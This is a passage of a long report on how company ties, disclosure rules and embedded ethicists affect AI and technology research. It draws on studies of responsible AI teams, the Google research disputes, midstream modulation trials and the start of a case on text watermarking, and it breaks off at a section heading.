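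The most common tie was a past paper written with a company employee, which is a much weaker link than a salary. Employment was fairly rare. But the search missed consulting, shares and unrestricted gifts. When Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked editors' CVs, they found that public records showed company funding for only 14% of the years in which the editors had received it.

### How company ties could bias research

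None of these figures shows that a researcher with company ties reached a wrong conclusion. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025), four of the critics describe how companies could influence research without fraud or even a conversation about results.

A company can influence research by choosing which topics to fund. In an invented example, 100 academics study social media, half of them looking at how users behave and half at how the platform's design affects users, and each publishes two papers a year. A company then funds 20 of those who study user behaviour, which lets each of them publish four. There are now 140 papers a year on user behaviour and still 100 on design. This makes users look more like the source of social media's problems, although no academic has changed their topic or their mind. Philosophers of science call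 this industrial selection, and a company could do the same by choosing whom to offer a joint appointment.

The pattern in the social media papers fits this. Bak-Coleman and colleagues sorted the papers into five clusters by the literature they cited. Ties were unusually common in the cluster on how people share misinformation, where many experiments tested whether people would share false headlines, and unusually rare in the cluster on how platforms work. In the other three clusters, including those on mental health and political behaviour, ties were about as common as in the whole sample. The study could not establish whether companies had drawn researchers toward studying misinformation or had funded people who already did. Yue's finding that professors' company papers shift toward computer science is ambiguous in the same way.

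Companies can control research more directly through access to data. Before the 2020 US election, Meta let academics run experiments on Facebook and Instagram, but every design needed its approval. The project's independent observer called this "independence by permission". It later emerged that Meta had introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content around the time of the study. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compared this to a factory fitting filters only while someone measures its pollution.

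They also give an example of how the choice of statistical test can matter. In the 2020 project, people who left the platform were less likely to vote for Trump. The p-value, which is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if leaving had no effect, was 0.015. After a correction for the number of outcomes tested, it rose to 0.076, and the researchers treated the result as not significant. Meta researchers studying the benefits of Facebook for well-being had earlier accepted any p-value below 0.1. The two studies were more than a decade apart and correcting for many tests is good practice, which makes the comparison less damning. But someone who read only the headline results would not know that a looser standard applied to the benefit than to the harm.

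Companies can also keep researchers quiet. Employees who study a product's harms usually sign non-disclosure agreements and need permission to publish, and a dual-role researcher may be under the same terms. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite four Meta employees who told the US Congress that the company had suppressed research on children's safety in virtual reality. The employees alleged that lawyers had advised researchers not to collect sensitive data about children. Meta answered that any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy. Outside academics may also stay quiet if they fear losing access to a company's data.

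Finally, academics lend companies credibility. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* gives an example involving dual-role researchers, a 2024 article on how governments should regulate AI. Five of its 17 authors had company roles that the article did not disclose. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and others had co-founded AI companies such as Databricks and Together.ai. Those jobs may not have affected their advice, but a policymaker who took them for independent academics would have lacked important information.

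Evidence of bias is much stronger in medicine. Bosten and Kleinberg cite a systematic review showing that studies funded by drug companies tend to favour the funder's product. They also cite an analysis of nutrition research in which fully industry-funded studies were about seven times as likely to reach favourable conclusions as studies without industry funding. Such comparisons are easier in medicine because many trials ask whether the same drug works, so reviewers can sort the results by funder. Responsible AI research has fewer shared questions, and two papers on fairness may use different definitions, test different systems and have no common result to compare. The counts of ties in computing therefore give good reason to look for bias, but they do not measure how much there is.

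### What academics get in return

Researchers who work with companies can reply that they would know much less if they didn't. Only the company can see what its users do, change the product for some of them and measure the difference. Ahmed and colleagues point out that some flaws in language models, such as toxic output, become evident only in very large models, which few universities can build. Companies also know which problems come up in practice.

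Companies also have more money. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, Meta spent $43.8 billion on research and development in 2024, while US federal grants for research on misinformation and disinformation totalled $267 million over four years. Meta could match the yearly average of those grants with about 0.15% of its research and development budget.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues accept much of this. These critics do not want to end collaboration, which they describe as a powerful way to carry academic insights into products and policies. Patel and colleagues made a similar claim in 2019, but neither group gives an example of a product that changed this way.

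In the social media papers, researchers with company ties did less of the work on how platforms operate and more on the sharing of misinformation, much of which researchers can study by showing headlines to volunteers. A better view inside the platforms should have helped more with the first kind of work, which suggests that access was not the main thing that ties brought to this field. This doesn't rule out that access helped, because independent researchers may have relied on data that platforms, especially Twitter, used to share freely.

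### Disclosure in computing and in medicine

Disclosure is the easiest remedy, but computing has been slow to adopt it. When Bosten and Kleinberg wrote in early 2025, the Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs the main language-processing conferences, did not require authors to declare conflicts of interest, although many journals did. Bosten and Kleinberg proposed a statement or a checkbox on the submission form. This would add little information about the ties they counted, because papers already list company affiliations, but it could reveal grants, shares and consulting.

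Requiring disclosure may not achieve much on its own. *Science*, *Nature* and *PNAS* all require it, yet 49% of the social media papers had a company tie and readers could find one in only 20%. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found ties for 42% of the 227 papers whose authors explicitly declared no competing interests. Disclosure had not clearly improved over time. Some of the missing disclosure is probably due to confusion, because the journals' rules cover different periods. An academic whose Meta grant ended four and a half years ago would have to declare it in *Science* but not in *Nature*. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also found authors who acknowledged company funding and declared no competing interests in the same paper, which people trying to hide a payment would be unlikely to do.

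They suggested clearer prompts when authors submit a paper, penalties for failing to declare interests, and a database of interests that journals would share. The database seems the most useful, since authors would not have to remember each rule and editors could check their declarations. Public funders could also use it to direct money to researchers without company support.

Experience in medicine suggests that even good disclosure leaves much of the problem unsolved. A reader who learns that a drug company paid for a trial can trust the result less, but cannot know about another trial that the company never published. Medicine therefore also has registries where researchers record a trial before the results are known. Journals that publish research on technology do not usually require registration, even for experiments on users' health and well-being. They also routinely exempt company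 research from the ethics board approval that university researchers need.

Registration would be harder to enforce in computing, because a large platform runs experiments as part of its daily business and can look at the results before deciding whether to invite academics. Bak-Coleman and colleagues therefore suggested that the law require companies to disclose at least what experiments they run, if not the results. They acknowledged that companies might do less internal research if they had to release it.

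## Interviews and surveys: how ethics work fares inside AI companies

Researchers have mostly studied what happens to ethical concerns inside companies by interviewing the people who work there. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, published in August 2026, reviews 161 studies, most of them based on interviews.

### What has improved and what has not

The reviewers began with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases and followed citations. They kept peer-reviewed studies of people who work on AI in companies, the oldest from 2019 and the newest from 2025. Interviews were the main method in 106 studies, which averaged 27 participants. Surveys appeared in 28 studies and workshops in 26, and some studies combined methods. Only two studies ran controlled experiments, so nearly all the evidence is what people said about their own work and employers.

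Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research. Another, Kenneth Holstein of Carnegie Mellon University, wrote one of the earliest studies in the collection with two of those five. All nine had written papers that qualified for the review, so they have some interest in finding that the field has made progress. But they give at least as much space to bad news as to good, which makes this less of a worry.

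In the earlier studies, many developers had not thought of fairness as relevant to their work. Those who tested for it usually did so after a public incident or on their own initiative, sometimes prompted by "water cooler conversations". Studies since 2023 describe routine fairness tests, specialist jobs such as responsible AI engineer, and employees whose performance targets include documenting how a model behaves. One study interviewed the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023, and they thought AI ethics had come to matter more. This is better evidence of a trend than most, because the difference cannot come from having interviewed different people.

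Companies' priorities seem to have changed much less. More than 120 of the 161 studies mention that companies put responsible AI behind other AI development, and this is as true of recent studies as of early ones. Responsible AI teams lacked staff, especially designers and people who deal with users, and often had to fit their tests into the product team's schedule. More than 120 studies also found that people doing this work lacked training. In one, participants tried to remove gender bias by deleting sex from the data, although a model can often infer it from other information. A fairness professor working part-time at the company could quickly correct that mistake, but could do much less about a shortage of time and staff.

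Human-centred design has made partial progress. Since 2023, more companies have involved users in testing, but usually through go-betweens such as user researchers and after the team has settled the main features, so users can report faults in a product but have little say in what it does.

The review also lists the main ways to win managers' support for this work. Staff can reduce the effort it takes, or point to long-term profit and reputation, customer demand, or current and future laws. All of these appeal to the company's interests rather than to academic principles. But according to some of the studies, arguments from profit tend to produce superficial compliance.

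The reviewers did not separate people with university posts from other staff, and few of the studies deal with generative AI or with companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Interviews also cannot measure effects. An employee who says the company now takes fairness seriously may be right or may have learned to say so, and in either case the product may treat its users no better than before.

### Researchers who lose sight of their own work

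Company researchers who publish papers are probably the full-time staff most like dual-role researchers. In *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers*, Deng, Barocas and Wortman Vaughan (2024) interviewed 25 people with experience of such work in the summer of 2023. Barocas and Wortman Vaughan worked at Microsoft Research, where Deng was an intern. The participants came from 12 technology companies, ten of which had at least 25,000 employees. In the same hour-long sessions, the participants also helped design a questionnaire for anticipating harm from research. Deng and colleagues recruited them partly through their own contacts, so the sample may lean toward people who already cared about the subject.

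Many participants believed that their research affected society only if the company built it into a product. This gave some a reason to think about harm. For example, one team that had been doing mostly theoretical work began to ask what could go wrong once its systems went into products. Others took the same belief as a reason not to think about harm, including a graphics researcher who saw no need to consider effects on society because the results were tools for other researchers.

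The researchers often did not know when or how a product team would use their work. One, who worked on mobile app accessibility, said non-disclosure agreements between teams at the same company hid whether anyone would adopt the research. Another worked closely with a team building a recommendation system but lost track of the research as soon as the team started to use it. Many participants concluded that product teams should take responsibility for any harm.

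This is a reasonable position for someone with no control over the product, but product teams may not know what the researchers know. One participant, who worked on AI that describes images for blind people, had written a paper on the models' limitations. By the time it appeared, the product team had built the models into new features to meet a quarterly goal. The participant said product teams generally don't read researchers' papers or guidelines, and thought compliance programmes or performance targets would reach them better.

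Three of the participants had spent several years as tenure-track professors. Two of them had worked in company laboratories first and were still at universities when Deng and colleagues interviewed them. All three said that impact through products distinguished company research from academic research. One explained that people at universities talk about new ideas, accepted papers, grants and citations, while colleagues at the company got excited when an idea was "in the hands of users". By this account, the participant had adopted the company's standard of success while working there. That standard is not obviously worse than the academic one, since human-centred design also starts from users.

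The same participant said that when you hand results to a product team, "you basically lose control". Another of the three had worked on a computer vision system that treated gender as binary. The research team wanted to address this before releasing the system, but felt pressure from the product manager to hurry. Deng and colleagues do not say who prevailed. Both participants were among nine who described colleagues overlooking advice about harm.

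Knowing both settings did not seem to have prepared the three participants with experience as professors especially well for this kind of problem. All three were among the participants who said they did not think about the societal impact statement, which some conferences require, until a paper was nearly due. All but two of the 25 participants confused preventing harm from research results with conducting research properly, for example by protecting the privacy of study subjects, so at least one of the three must have made this mistake.

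University ethics boards may encourage the confusion, because they consider risks to participants and deliberately exclude the findings' possible effects on society. The ethics a professor learns at a university may therefore help more with running a study than with judging a product.

Three people are too few to generalise from, and they held their university and company jobs one after the other. Someone who works at the company one day a week would probably find it even harder to get an idea into a product, although a well-known professor might get into meetings that junior staff do not.

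### Ethics staff without authority

Other employees have the job of getting product teams to consider ethics. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, mostly current or former members of responsible AI teams, and spent about 40 hours at talks and other events. One of the four authors worked at Google. The researchers contacted more than 150 people, but many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or legal advice. People with the most sensitive stories may therefore be missing.

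Product teams were mostly friendly to the ethics staff, but the staff had no power to require changes. Ali and colleagues call them ethics entrepreneurs because they had to persuade people to support new practices that the organisation did not back itself. Teams often consulted them only after a model was finished and its launch was close. One participant said that no vice-president would argue for delaying someone else's launch over an ethical issue.

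Companies also judged teams by numbers such as revenue and monthly users. A doctoral student on an internship had to find evidence that the company would lose more money by leaving its product alone than by slowing it down to prevent harm, and never saw evidence that strong. The company reorganised its teams so often that the student had three bosses in three months, and the reorganisations also broke up the relationships that ethics staff relied on.

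Some participants succeeded. One rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with engineers and offered to help them make a better product. Another asked who had influence on a team before presenting results to it. Success depended heavily on whom they were trying to persuade, which might favour a professor whose work the engineers already admired but would also favour someone who was there every day.

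Many product managers may never meet the ethics staff. Ali and colleagues wrote to ten they knew at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their own company. They also interviewed a director who had never consulted the company's fairness team and said that fairness problems "rarely surface" there, although academics had repeatedly criticised the company for racial bias in its algorithms. These numbers are very small, but they come from the people ethics staff are trying to influence, who have less reason than the staff to exaggerate the staff's difficulties. Ali and colleagues also cite a survey of algorithm auditors in which 80% had made recommendations that nobody carried out.

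Because the work depended on individuals, they also carried the risk. One man who had started his company's AI ethics work left because he feared he would have to become a whistleblower, with no protection. Participants thought the risk was greater for people from marginalised groups, who were often the most committed to the work. A few participants described a more formal system, in which every team had to assess a product's impact at the start and a committee had to approve sensitive uses. They mostly liked it. Such a system would presumably also help a part-time professor, who could advise the committee instead of having to win over each team separately.

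### Google's review of research papers

Several of these participants mentioned Timnit Gebru as an example of the risk. Gebru co-led Google's ethical AI team and in 2020 co-wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, including bias and environmental impact. According to *Timnit Gebru*, a case study by the AI whistleblowing organisation AIWI, senior managers told her to retract the paper or remove the names of Google's researchers. She left that December after a dispute with them. MultiLingual's *Timnit Gebru and The Problem with Large Language Models* reports that Google fired her, while Google maintains that she resigned.

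Jeff Dean, then Google's head of AI, said that the authors had submitted the paper for review too late and had ignored relevant research. Gebru's team replied that Google applied its deadline unevenly, as The Verge Today (2020) reported. More than 1,400 Google employees signed a letter of protest, according to MIT Technology Review (2020). In 2021 Google also fired Margaret Mitchell, another leading researcher on the team. It accused her of breaking its code of conduct by saving work emails to a personal account, according to *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, a spring 2023 New York Times report reprinted by Communications Today.

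Google also gave papers on sensitive topics an extra review. New Statesman (2021) reported that leaked documents showed the company encouraging researchers to "strike a positive tone" about its technology. A change of tone is harder for outsiders to detect than a blocked paper, because the paper still appears and counts as ethics research. By 2023, Google and OpenAI were also holding back research for competitive reasons, according to Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*. This makes it harder to tell why a particular paper is missing.

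### Release decisions and the closure of ethics teams

The outcome of an ethical objection can depend heavily on competition, as Google's chatbots show. In 2020 Google judged its chatbot Meena too risky to release. In March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, two Google reviewers recommended blocking another chatbot, Bard. Two people told The New York Times that the reviewers' director, Jen Gennai, removed the recommendation from their document and played down the risks. Gennai said that she had added risks to the document and that the reviewers were not supposed to say whether an experiment should go ahead. Google released Bard to a limited number of users that month.

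A professor who advised caution in both 2020 and 2023 would have seemed influential the first time and powerless the second. A single case in which a company did what its ethicist wanted may therefore not show that the ethicist had influence.

Companies were also cutting their ethics teams at the time, as Fortune (2023) reported. Twitter cut its machine-learning ethics team in November 2022, soon after Elon Musk bought the company. Microsoft moved most members of its Ethics and Society team to other groups in October 2022 and laid off the rest in March 2023. Meta broke up its responsible AI team in 2023, according to *硅谷大厂又不需要伦理学家了* ("Silicon Valley's giants no longer need ethicists"), an essay by 波波夫 (2026) from the research institute of the Chinese company Tencent.

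Ethics work can continue after a company closes its ethics team. Microsoft said hundreds of its employees still worked on ethics, and staff inside a product team may learn of a problem earlier than staff in a separate group. But closures can make the remaining staff less willing to speak up. One participant in the study by Deng and colleagues said earlier layoffs of AI ethics researchers had discouraged them and their colleagues from telling managers about possible harm.

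Similar events continued in 2026, though many of them involved safety staff, whose work only partly overlaps with ethics:

- In February, safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly quit, as Barrett (2026), in *AI safety shake-up*, reported.
- In July, OpenAI's head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left less than a year after taking the job, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining* (2026). OpenAI praised her work but said that it would no longer have a single head of ethics.
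- OpenAI reportedly also disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, covered the original report. OpenAI disputes it and says that the team still exists, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*.
- In August, Google was moving its 90-person AI responsibility team out of DeepMind and into global affairs. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* describes fears that the team would lose access and independence.
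- In October, OpenAI defended firing safety researchers over an alleged "breach of trust". The researchers said that this would make others afraid to raise concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*.

Such reports probably make companies look worse than they are, because objections that succeed in private rarely make the news. But they suggest that a professor cannot count on having the same colleagues from one year to the next.

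### Does a university post make it safer to object?

A tenured professor who falls out with a company still has a salary, students and somewhere to publish, whereas a full-time ethics researcher may have to look for another job, quite possibly at a competitor with the same practices. If ethics staff stay quiet because of personal risk, people with joint appointments can be expected to object more often and more firmly.

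El Mahdi El Mhamdi's experience supports part of this. While working part-time at Google and also serving as a university professor, he argued in a paper that the largest AI models are more vulnerable to attack and pose unusual privacy risks. In January 2022 Google refused to let him publish it, and the company's reviewers asked for substantial changes. He declined to make them and released the paper through École Polytechnique, a French engineering university. In 2023 he resigned from Google, partly over what he called "research censorship". He still had an academic career, and École Polytechnique has since described him as a professor starting a project on AI safety there.

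The university gave El Mhamdi a way to publish and a job to return to, but there is no sign that it made Google more willing to listen. An executive presentation at Google later warned of similar privacy problems, though the Times did not connect it to his paper. His critical paper reached the public, and Google lost him as a critic. This was a good result for academic freedom, but it was not what Patel and colleagues had in mind in 2019.

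People without a university post also resign on principle. In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), a researcher describes leaving over the company's deal with the Pentagon, after writing long proposals and talking to senior managers. One reader commented that people with less money would find it easier to do the same if they saw a safety organisation supporting those who quit. Savings can therefore provide some of the security that tenure does, and a well-paid company researcher may have more savings than a professor.

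A joint appointment can also make objecting harder. The professor and the university may both depend on the company for data or grants, for example. Managers may keep a part-time employee away from sensitive decisions, or care little about a threat to resign if they would lose only one day of work a week. Someone who can leave easily may also leave early, when a colleague with no alternative would have stayed and kept arguing.

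Nobody seems to have tested which of these effects is larger. Ali and colleagues interviewed doctoral students who had worked at technology companies and had a university to go back to. One still described having to be very diplomatic with engineers and careful not to ask for too much of their time. But doctoral students often want a job in the industry later, so their experience is weak evidence of how a tenured professor would behave.

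A direct test would follow researchers whose employer had asked them to change or withdraw a paper, and compare those with a university post to those without one. It should record both who objected and what the company did next. El Mhamdi objected about as firmly as an employee can, and Google released Bard a little over a year after refusing to let him publish.

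## Intervention studies: placing ethicists and social scientists in research teams

Some researchers place a social scientist or an ethicist in a research team for a few weeks, ask about the team's decisions and record what changes. This can show what happens when an outsider joins a team that has never had one, whereas interviews can show only how ethics work usually fares inside a company. Like a dual-role researcher, the visitor works inside one organisation and belongs to another, so these studies come closest to testing the 2019 claim directly. Much of this work took place in nanotechnology and biology laboratories rather than AI companies.

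### How midstream modulation works

Erik Fisher of Arizona State University developed midstream modulation, a widely used method for such visits. Researchers make many small decisions in the midstream, the stage between funding (upstream) and the use of the results (downstream). The method tries to widen what they take into account without radically changing the project. *nanotechnology and society* summarises an early study in which an "embedded humanist" spent twelve weeks with three graduate engineers at a university. US law already called for nanotechnology research to take account of society, but there was no clear method for doing so.

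The visitor usually meets each researcher once a week to talk through a decision. Yaddanapudi, Fisher and Hahn (2026), in *Enhancing translation capacities of COVID-19 researchers through interdisciplinary collaboration*, set out the four parts of the conversation:

- Opportunity: a decision the researcher has to make soon.
- Considerations: the factors that bear on it.
- Alternatives: different ways to respond.
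- Outcomes: the most probable choice and what might follow from it.

Suppose an AI researcher has to choose recordings to train a speech recogniser. The researcher mentions price and sound quality as considerations. The visitor asks who will use the product, and the researcher adds that many users will speak English as a second language. This suggests the alternative of buying recordings with a wider range of accents. They discuss the likely outcomes, such as a higher cost and fewer errors for those users.

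The visitor should not recommend the accents. Yaddanapudi and colleagues argue that the question format keeps the visitor's values out of the conversation. This seems optimistic, because someone who hears questions about society every week can probably guess which answers the visitor would like.

The attempt at neutrality also limits what the method can show about joint appointments. *Integrating Value Considerations in the Decision Making for the Design of Biorefineries* contrasts midstream modulation with value-sensitive design, and notes that midstream modulation does not explicitly aim to direct the outcome of research. But a professor who thinks a company should collect less personal data wants a particular outcome. Midstream modulation can test whether an outsider's questions make researchers think more broadly, but researchers who do so may still decide to collect the data.

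Fisher's framework has three stages. In de facto modulation, social factors influence a decision without the researcher noticing. In reflexive modulation, the researcher notices them. In deliberate modulation, the researcher acts differently as a result. A product can only improve if someone reaches the deliberate stage.

### A conference talk at DSM

Flipse, van der Sanden and Osseweijer (2012), in *Midstream Modulation in Biotechnology Industry*, tried the method at Royal DSM, a Dutch science company with more than 22,000 employees. All three worked at Delft University of Technology, and Dutch research funders paid for the study. Flipse was the visitor, and DSM assigned him five researchers working on different parts of a project to make a chemical using micro-organisms and renewable resources instead of petroleum. Each researcher had ten weekly interviews, plus one before and one after,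 which produced about 60 hours of recordings in all. The academic version of the method looked at decisions from a technical and a social perspective, and Flipse and his co-authors added an economic one.

In the decision they describe most fully, DSM's business department stopped the project's lead geneticist from presenting a poster at a conference, as he told Flipse in October 2009. In his summary, he had written little more than that the company had made a yeast that produced the chemical, but the department thought even this would reveal too much to the market.

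The two of them discussed the arguments for and against a presentation. It could bring recognition to the geneticist and perhaps to DSM, and other scientists could learn from it and might offer useful advice, but competitors would find out that DSM was working with yeast. The geneticist also thought the refusal was hard to reconcile with DSM's claim to practise open innovation. He decided to lobby for permission to speak the following year.

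By January, the geneticist could explain that DSM now needed to convince the market that its process was unique and much greener than one using a different organism. Flipse and colleagues count this as a deliberate change, because his argument had shifted from the interests of science to sustainability and business.

It is not clear how much the weekly questions contributed. The managers had first said "not yet" rather than never, so they might have agreed anyway, and Flipse had also raised the matter himself with the executives and the team leader. If his intervention persuaded them, the case is weaker evidence for the method but better evidence for joint appointments, since a dual-role researcher could do the same. Either way, the geneticist got to share some of his results, which academics value, but the justification was that sharing them would help sell the product.

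The changes among the other four researchers were smaller:

| Researcher's job | Change that Flipse and colleagues recorded |
|---|---|
| Computer modelling | Looked for more convincing arguments to persuade the team to use a research method |
| Fermentation | Organised a symposium for colleagues on communicating results, including sustainability |
| Purification | Set out to gather information, some of it on sustainability, to persuade managers to use a particular machine |
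| Quality control | Concluded that an independent body should check the sustainability calculations, which DSM already arranged |

None of these is a change to the product, and most are about how to persuade or inform other people at DSM. They could still matter, because the purification step used much of the process's energy and a better machine might have used less. The study ended before anyone could find out whether they did.

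All five researchers could say more about the social side of their work after the interviews than before. Some of the improvement was probably in vocabulary. Their project aimed throughout to replace a petrochemical product with a greener one. At the start, the fermentation researcher said he thought sustainability was one of its goals for society but wasn't sure, and at the end he stated this goal without hesitation.

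### What DSM valued

The researchers liked the interviews. One said the interviews saved time in other parts of the project by helping him focus. Another said he usually followed his intuition under time pressure, and that the questions had made him reconsider the alternatives. Four of the five had expected the interviews to be a task on top of their jobs. Afterwards, all five said this kind of discussion was, or could be, part of their work.

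DSM's managers were less satisfied. They agreed that the visit had helped individuals, but had hoped for a clearer benefit to the company. In response, Flipse and colleagues proposed linking social and ethical questions to key performance indicators, the measures companies use to judge their projects. This might keep managers interested, but it would also favour ethical questions that help improve those measures. DSM evidently saw some use for social scientists, since it later hired two ethnographers to study and improve its research environment.

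Flipse and his co-authors acknowledged that the researchers may have learned to give answers that pleased the visitor, and may have returned to their old habits once he left. They replied that some behaviour had also changed, such as the geneticist's approach to management. This is reasonable, but they had no comparison group. A similar team without a visitor might also have found better arguments for its conference talk over the same few months.

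### The same method in about 20 laboratories

*STIR* (Fisher and Guston, 2011) describes Socio-Technical Integration Research, a programme that took midstream modulation to about 20 laboratories with funding from the US National Science Foundation. Ten doctoral students in the social sciences and humanities each joined two laboratories in similar fields, nearly always in different countries. Other researchers, including Flipse, ran associated studies.

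Scientists often said at first that they had no decisions to discuss. The director of one genetics laboratory told a student, "We don't really make decisions around here." Some weeks into the studies, many participants came to see their work differently, and one interrupted a conversation to say, "I guess this really is a decision!"

Some laboratories also changed what they did. One started a newsletter for patients. In another, several people began wearing lab coats again after a student asked critical questions about safety. A researcher studying whether nanoparticles in dishwasher detergent stick to plates had found nothing in the wet part of the cycle. He switched to the dry part, which had come up in an earlier conversation with the visitor, and got much more revealing results.

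In the most awkward case, a researcher stopped throwing nanomaterials away with ordinary rubbish after talking to the visiting student, and called a meeting to decide whether they were hazardous. The group could not settle the question. The researcher said the discussion may have been a "waste of time" because it had slowed his work without a clear benefit. He and the student later began writing an opinion piece arguing that such discussions can expose gaps in policy that a single laboratory cannot fix.

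The switch to the dry cycle helped the research. The question about waste was more ethically serious, but it delayed the work and annoyed the researcher. Because companies have product deadlines, a professor working at one would probably find an even larger difference in how colleagues receive these two kinds of contribution.

Fisher and Guston report that a year and a half after one visit, the laboratory's director said some changes had lasted and others had not. The director thought a change lasted only if it related to what the graduate student wanted from the research. This is one person's impression, but it suggests that a visitor should look for ethical improvements that also serve the researcher's goals.

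The visitors also found that technical skill earned them trust. One student learned to copy DNA well enough to impress the geneticists, and could then ask more searching questions. Another took a graduate physics course and met its instructor every week. A dual-role researcher in AI would usually have this standing from the first day.

The report is limited as evidence because Fisher led the programme and was describing its results to the funder. He and Guston describe successes in some detail but do not say what share of the decisions changed, and the programme had no comparison laboratories without visitors. The report does establish that changes in practice sometimes follow a visitor's questions, including changes that researchers did not expect.

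More recent studies have not been much larger. Yaddanapudi and colleagues recruited five early-career researchers from a large German COVID-19 project and called this a fairly typical number. One left after five weeks for lack of time. Among the other four, most of the recorded changes were in awareness or attitude. One participant, for instance, first listed only project partners and companies as stakeholders, and later added anyone who uses public spaces. A different interview answer does not establish that this change in attitude led to a different design.

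### Embedded ethics and controlled experiments in AI

Yaddanapudi and colleagues mention AI among the fields in which researchers have used Fisher's method. In 2020, Stuart McLennan and colleagues proposed embedded ethics specifically for AI. In their approach, ethicists join the development team from the beginning and work with the developers regularly, so that the team can deal with ethical problems while the system is still easy to change. Because the ethicists contribute ethical analysis as well as questions, embedded ethics matches the 2019 claim more closely than midstream modulation does, but the 2020 paper includes no test of its effect on products.

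*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* does not name the two controlled experiments among its 161 studies, but two works in its bibliography are probable candidates. One is a 2021 study by Karen Boyd on datasheets, documents that describe a dataset's origins and contents. Boyd gave some machine learning engineers a datasheet for a problematic dataset, and they raised ethical issues earlier and more often than engineers without one. The other is a 2024 study by Arlette Danielle Román Almánzar and colleagues of how programmers' attitudes to social responsibility affect their intention to correct bias.

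Even if these are the right two studies, neither tested the effect of putting an ethicist in the team. Boyd's result is still encouraging for academics who want to influence companies without working there every day, because a document can reach many more engineers than a visitor can. However, noticing a problem in an exercise is easier than delaying a real product to fix it.

The same review found 19 studies that proposed new tools or procedures for a particular use or stage of AI development. Researchers often designed these with their intended users. For example, ten AI practitioners helped design Farsight, which prompts developers to think about possible harms while they build a prototype with a language model. But the reviewers observed that academics often evaluate their tools without the deadlines and other constraints of ordinary development. They recommended more field testing and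 suggested that researchers embed themselves in companies to do it.

Experience in medical AI suggests what conflicts an embedded ethicist might face. The review cites a 2024 study by Laura Arbelaez Ossa and colleagues, who found that work between companies and healthcare experts often exposed conflicts between commercial and medical priorities. The experts worried that the pressure to launch quickly and make a profit was at odds with standards of patient care. They brought different principles to the discussion, as Patel and colleagues hoped academics would. Whether such principles prevail depends on who has the authority to delay the launch.

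### How far the results carry over to joint appointments

Many other organisations host researchers from outside. Kneale, Stansfield and colleagues (2024), in *The implementation of embedded researchers in policy, public services, and commercial settings*, found 229 evaluations of such arrangements, dating from 1994 to 2021. One definition they quote describes people who work inside a host organisation as staff while keeping an academic affiliation, which is almost exactly a joint appointment. They included descriptive case studies and researchers' reflections on their own placements as well as measured outcomes, and did not grade the quality of individual studies, so the number of evaluations is little evidence of how well such posts work.

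These evaluations examine ways to help organisations do or use research, not specifically ways to bring in ethics. Kneale and colleagues also excluded permanent and open-ended posts, so their map would not include a trial of the longest joint appointments. Neither the DSM study nor the multi-laboratory programme assigned visitors to teams at random.

The most obvious difference between a visitor and a dual-role researcher is how long they spend at the company. Flipse recorded about 60 hours of interviews, and a professor who works at a company one day a week is there that long in under two months. But Flipse was there to ask about decisions, while the professor probably has a technical project to finish, so a longer stay does not guarantee more time on ethics.

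Long stays also have a drawback, because after several years a professor may stop noticing things that a newcomer would question. Kneale and colleagues describe a tension between immersion in the host organisation and distance from it, since an embedded researcher should be both a colleague and a "fresh pair of eyes". One of the DSM researchers, however, said that Flipse could not have contributed as a complete outsider and had to "really dive into the company".

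Who pays the researcher also matters. The company did not pay Flipse's salary, but he still had to sign a confidentiality agreement and keep the managers' goodwill. He and his co-authors warned that criticism beyond what the hosts would tolerate could damage the relationship. A professor on the company's payroll has more to lose, but managers who chose the professor and pay for the advice may be more inclined to listen to it.

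Joint appointees probably have the advantage of seniority. DSM's geneticist could not decide for himself whether to speak at a conference, however much he reflected on it. Brian Wynne's commentary on midstream modulation, *Lab Work Goes Social, and Vice Versa* (2011), suggested using the method higher up in institutions. A professor who directs a company laboratory is already at that level and can change a research plan without first persuading several layers of management.

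The visits probably look more effective than they would be elsewhere, because DSM's managers and the directors of the university laboratories all agreed to take part. A company that would refuse such a visitor may also ignore a professor's objections. A study of willing hosts cannot measure the size of this selection bias.

A company that already employs a part-time ethics professor could run a much better test without assigning jobs at random. It could draw lots to decide which product teams the professor advises this year and which wait until next year, then count changes to products and launch dates instead of relying on interviews. This would measure the effect of the professor's advice, but not what the company would have done if it had hired someone else.

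The test would need a lot of teams. Suppose the professor advised ten teams while ten others waited, and six of the advised teams changed a product to protect its users, compared with two of the waiting teams. Even if the advice made no difference, a gap at least this large, in either direction, would appear about 17% of the time.

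## Text watermarking: one professor's proposal at three companies

In 2022 Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, began a two-year leave at OpenAI. That autumn, before the company released ChatGPT, he designed a watermark for the text its models write, a statistical pattern that readers cannot notice but software with a secret key can find. OpenAI built a working version but did not release it. Google DeepMind put a very similar watermark into its Gemini models, and Anthropic announced one for its Claude models in August 2026. The three companies had access to much the same idea and acted differently, so the case allows a rough comparison, which the visits to DSM and the university laboratories did not.

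Aaronson had spent most of his career on the limits of quantum computers. He recalls in *Theory and AI Alignment* that the team that recruited him was most excited about whether theorems about checking proofs could help a weak but trustworthy judge get the truth out of a more powerful AI. Watermarking was closer to the worries of his university colleagues, many of whom have begged him for a way to tell whether students use AI to cheat. He was a temporary contractor and had no shares in OpenAI, so he would not have lost money if a watermark drove customers away.

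### How the watermark works

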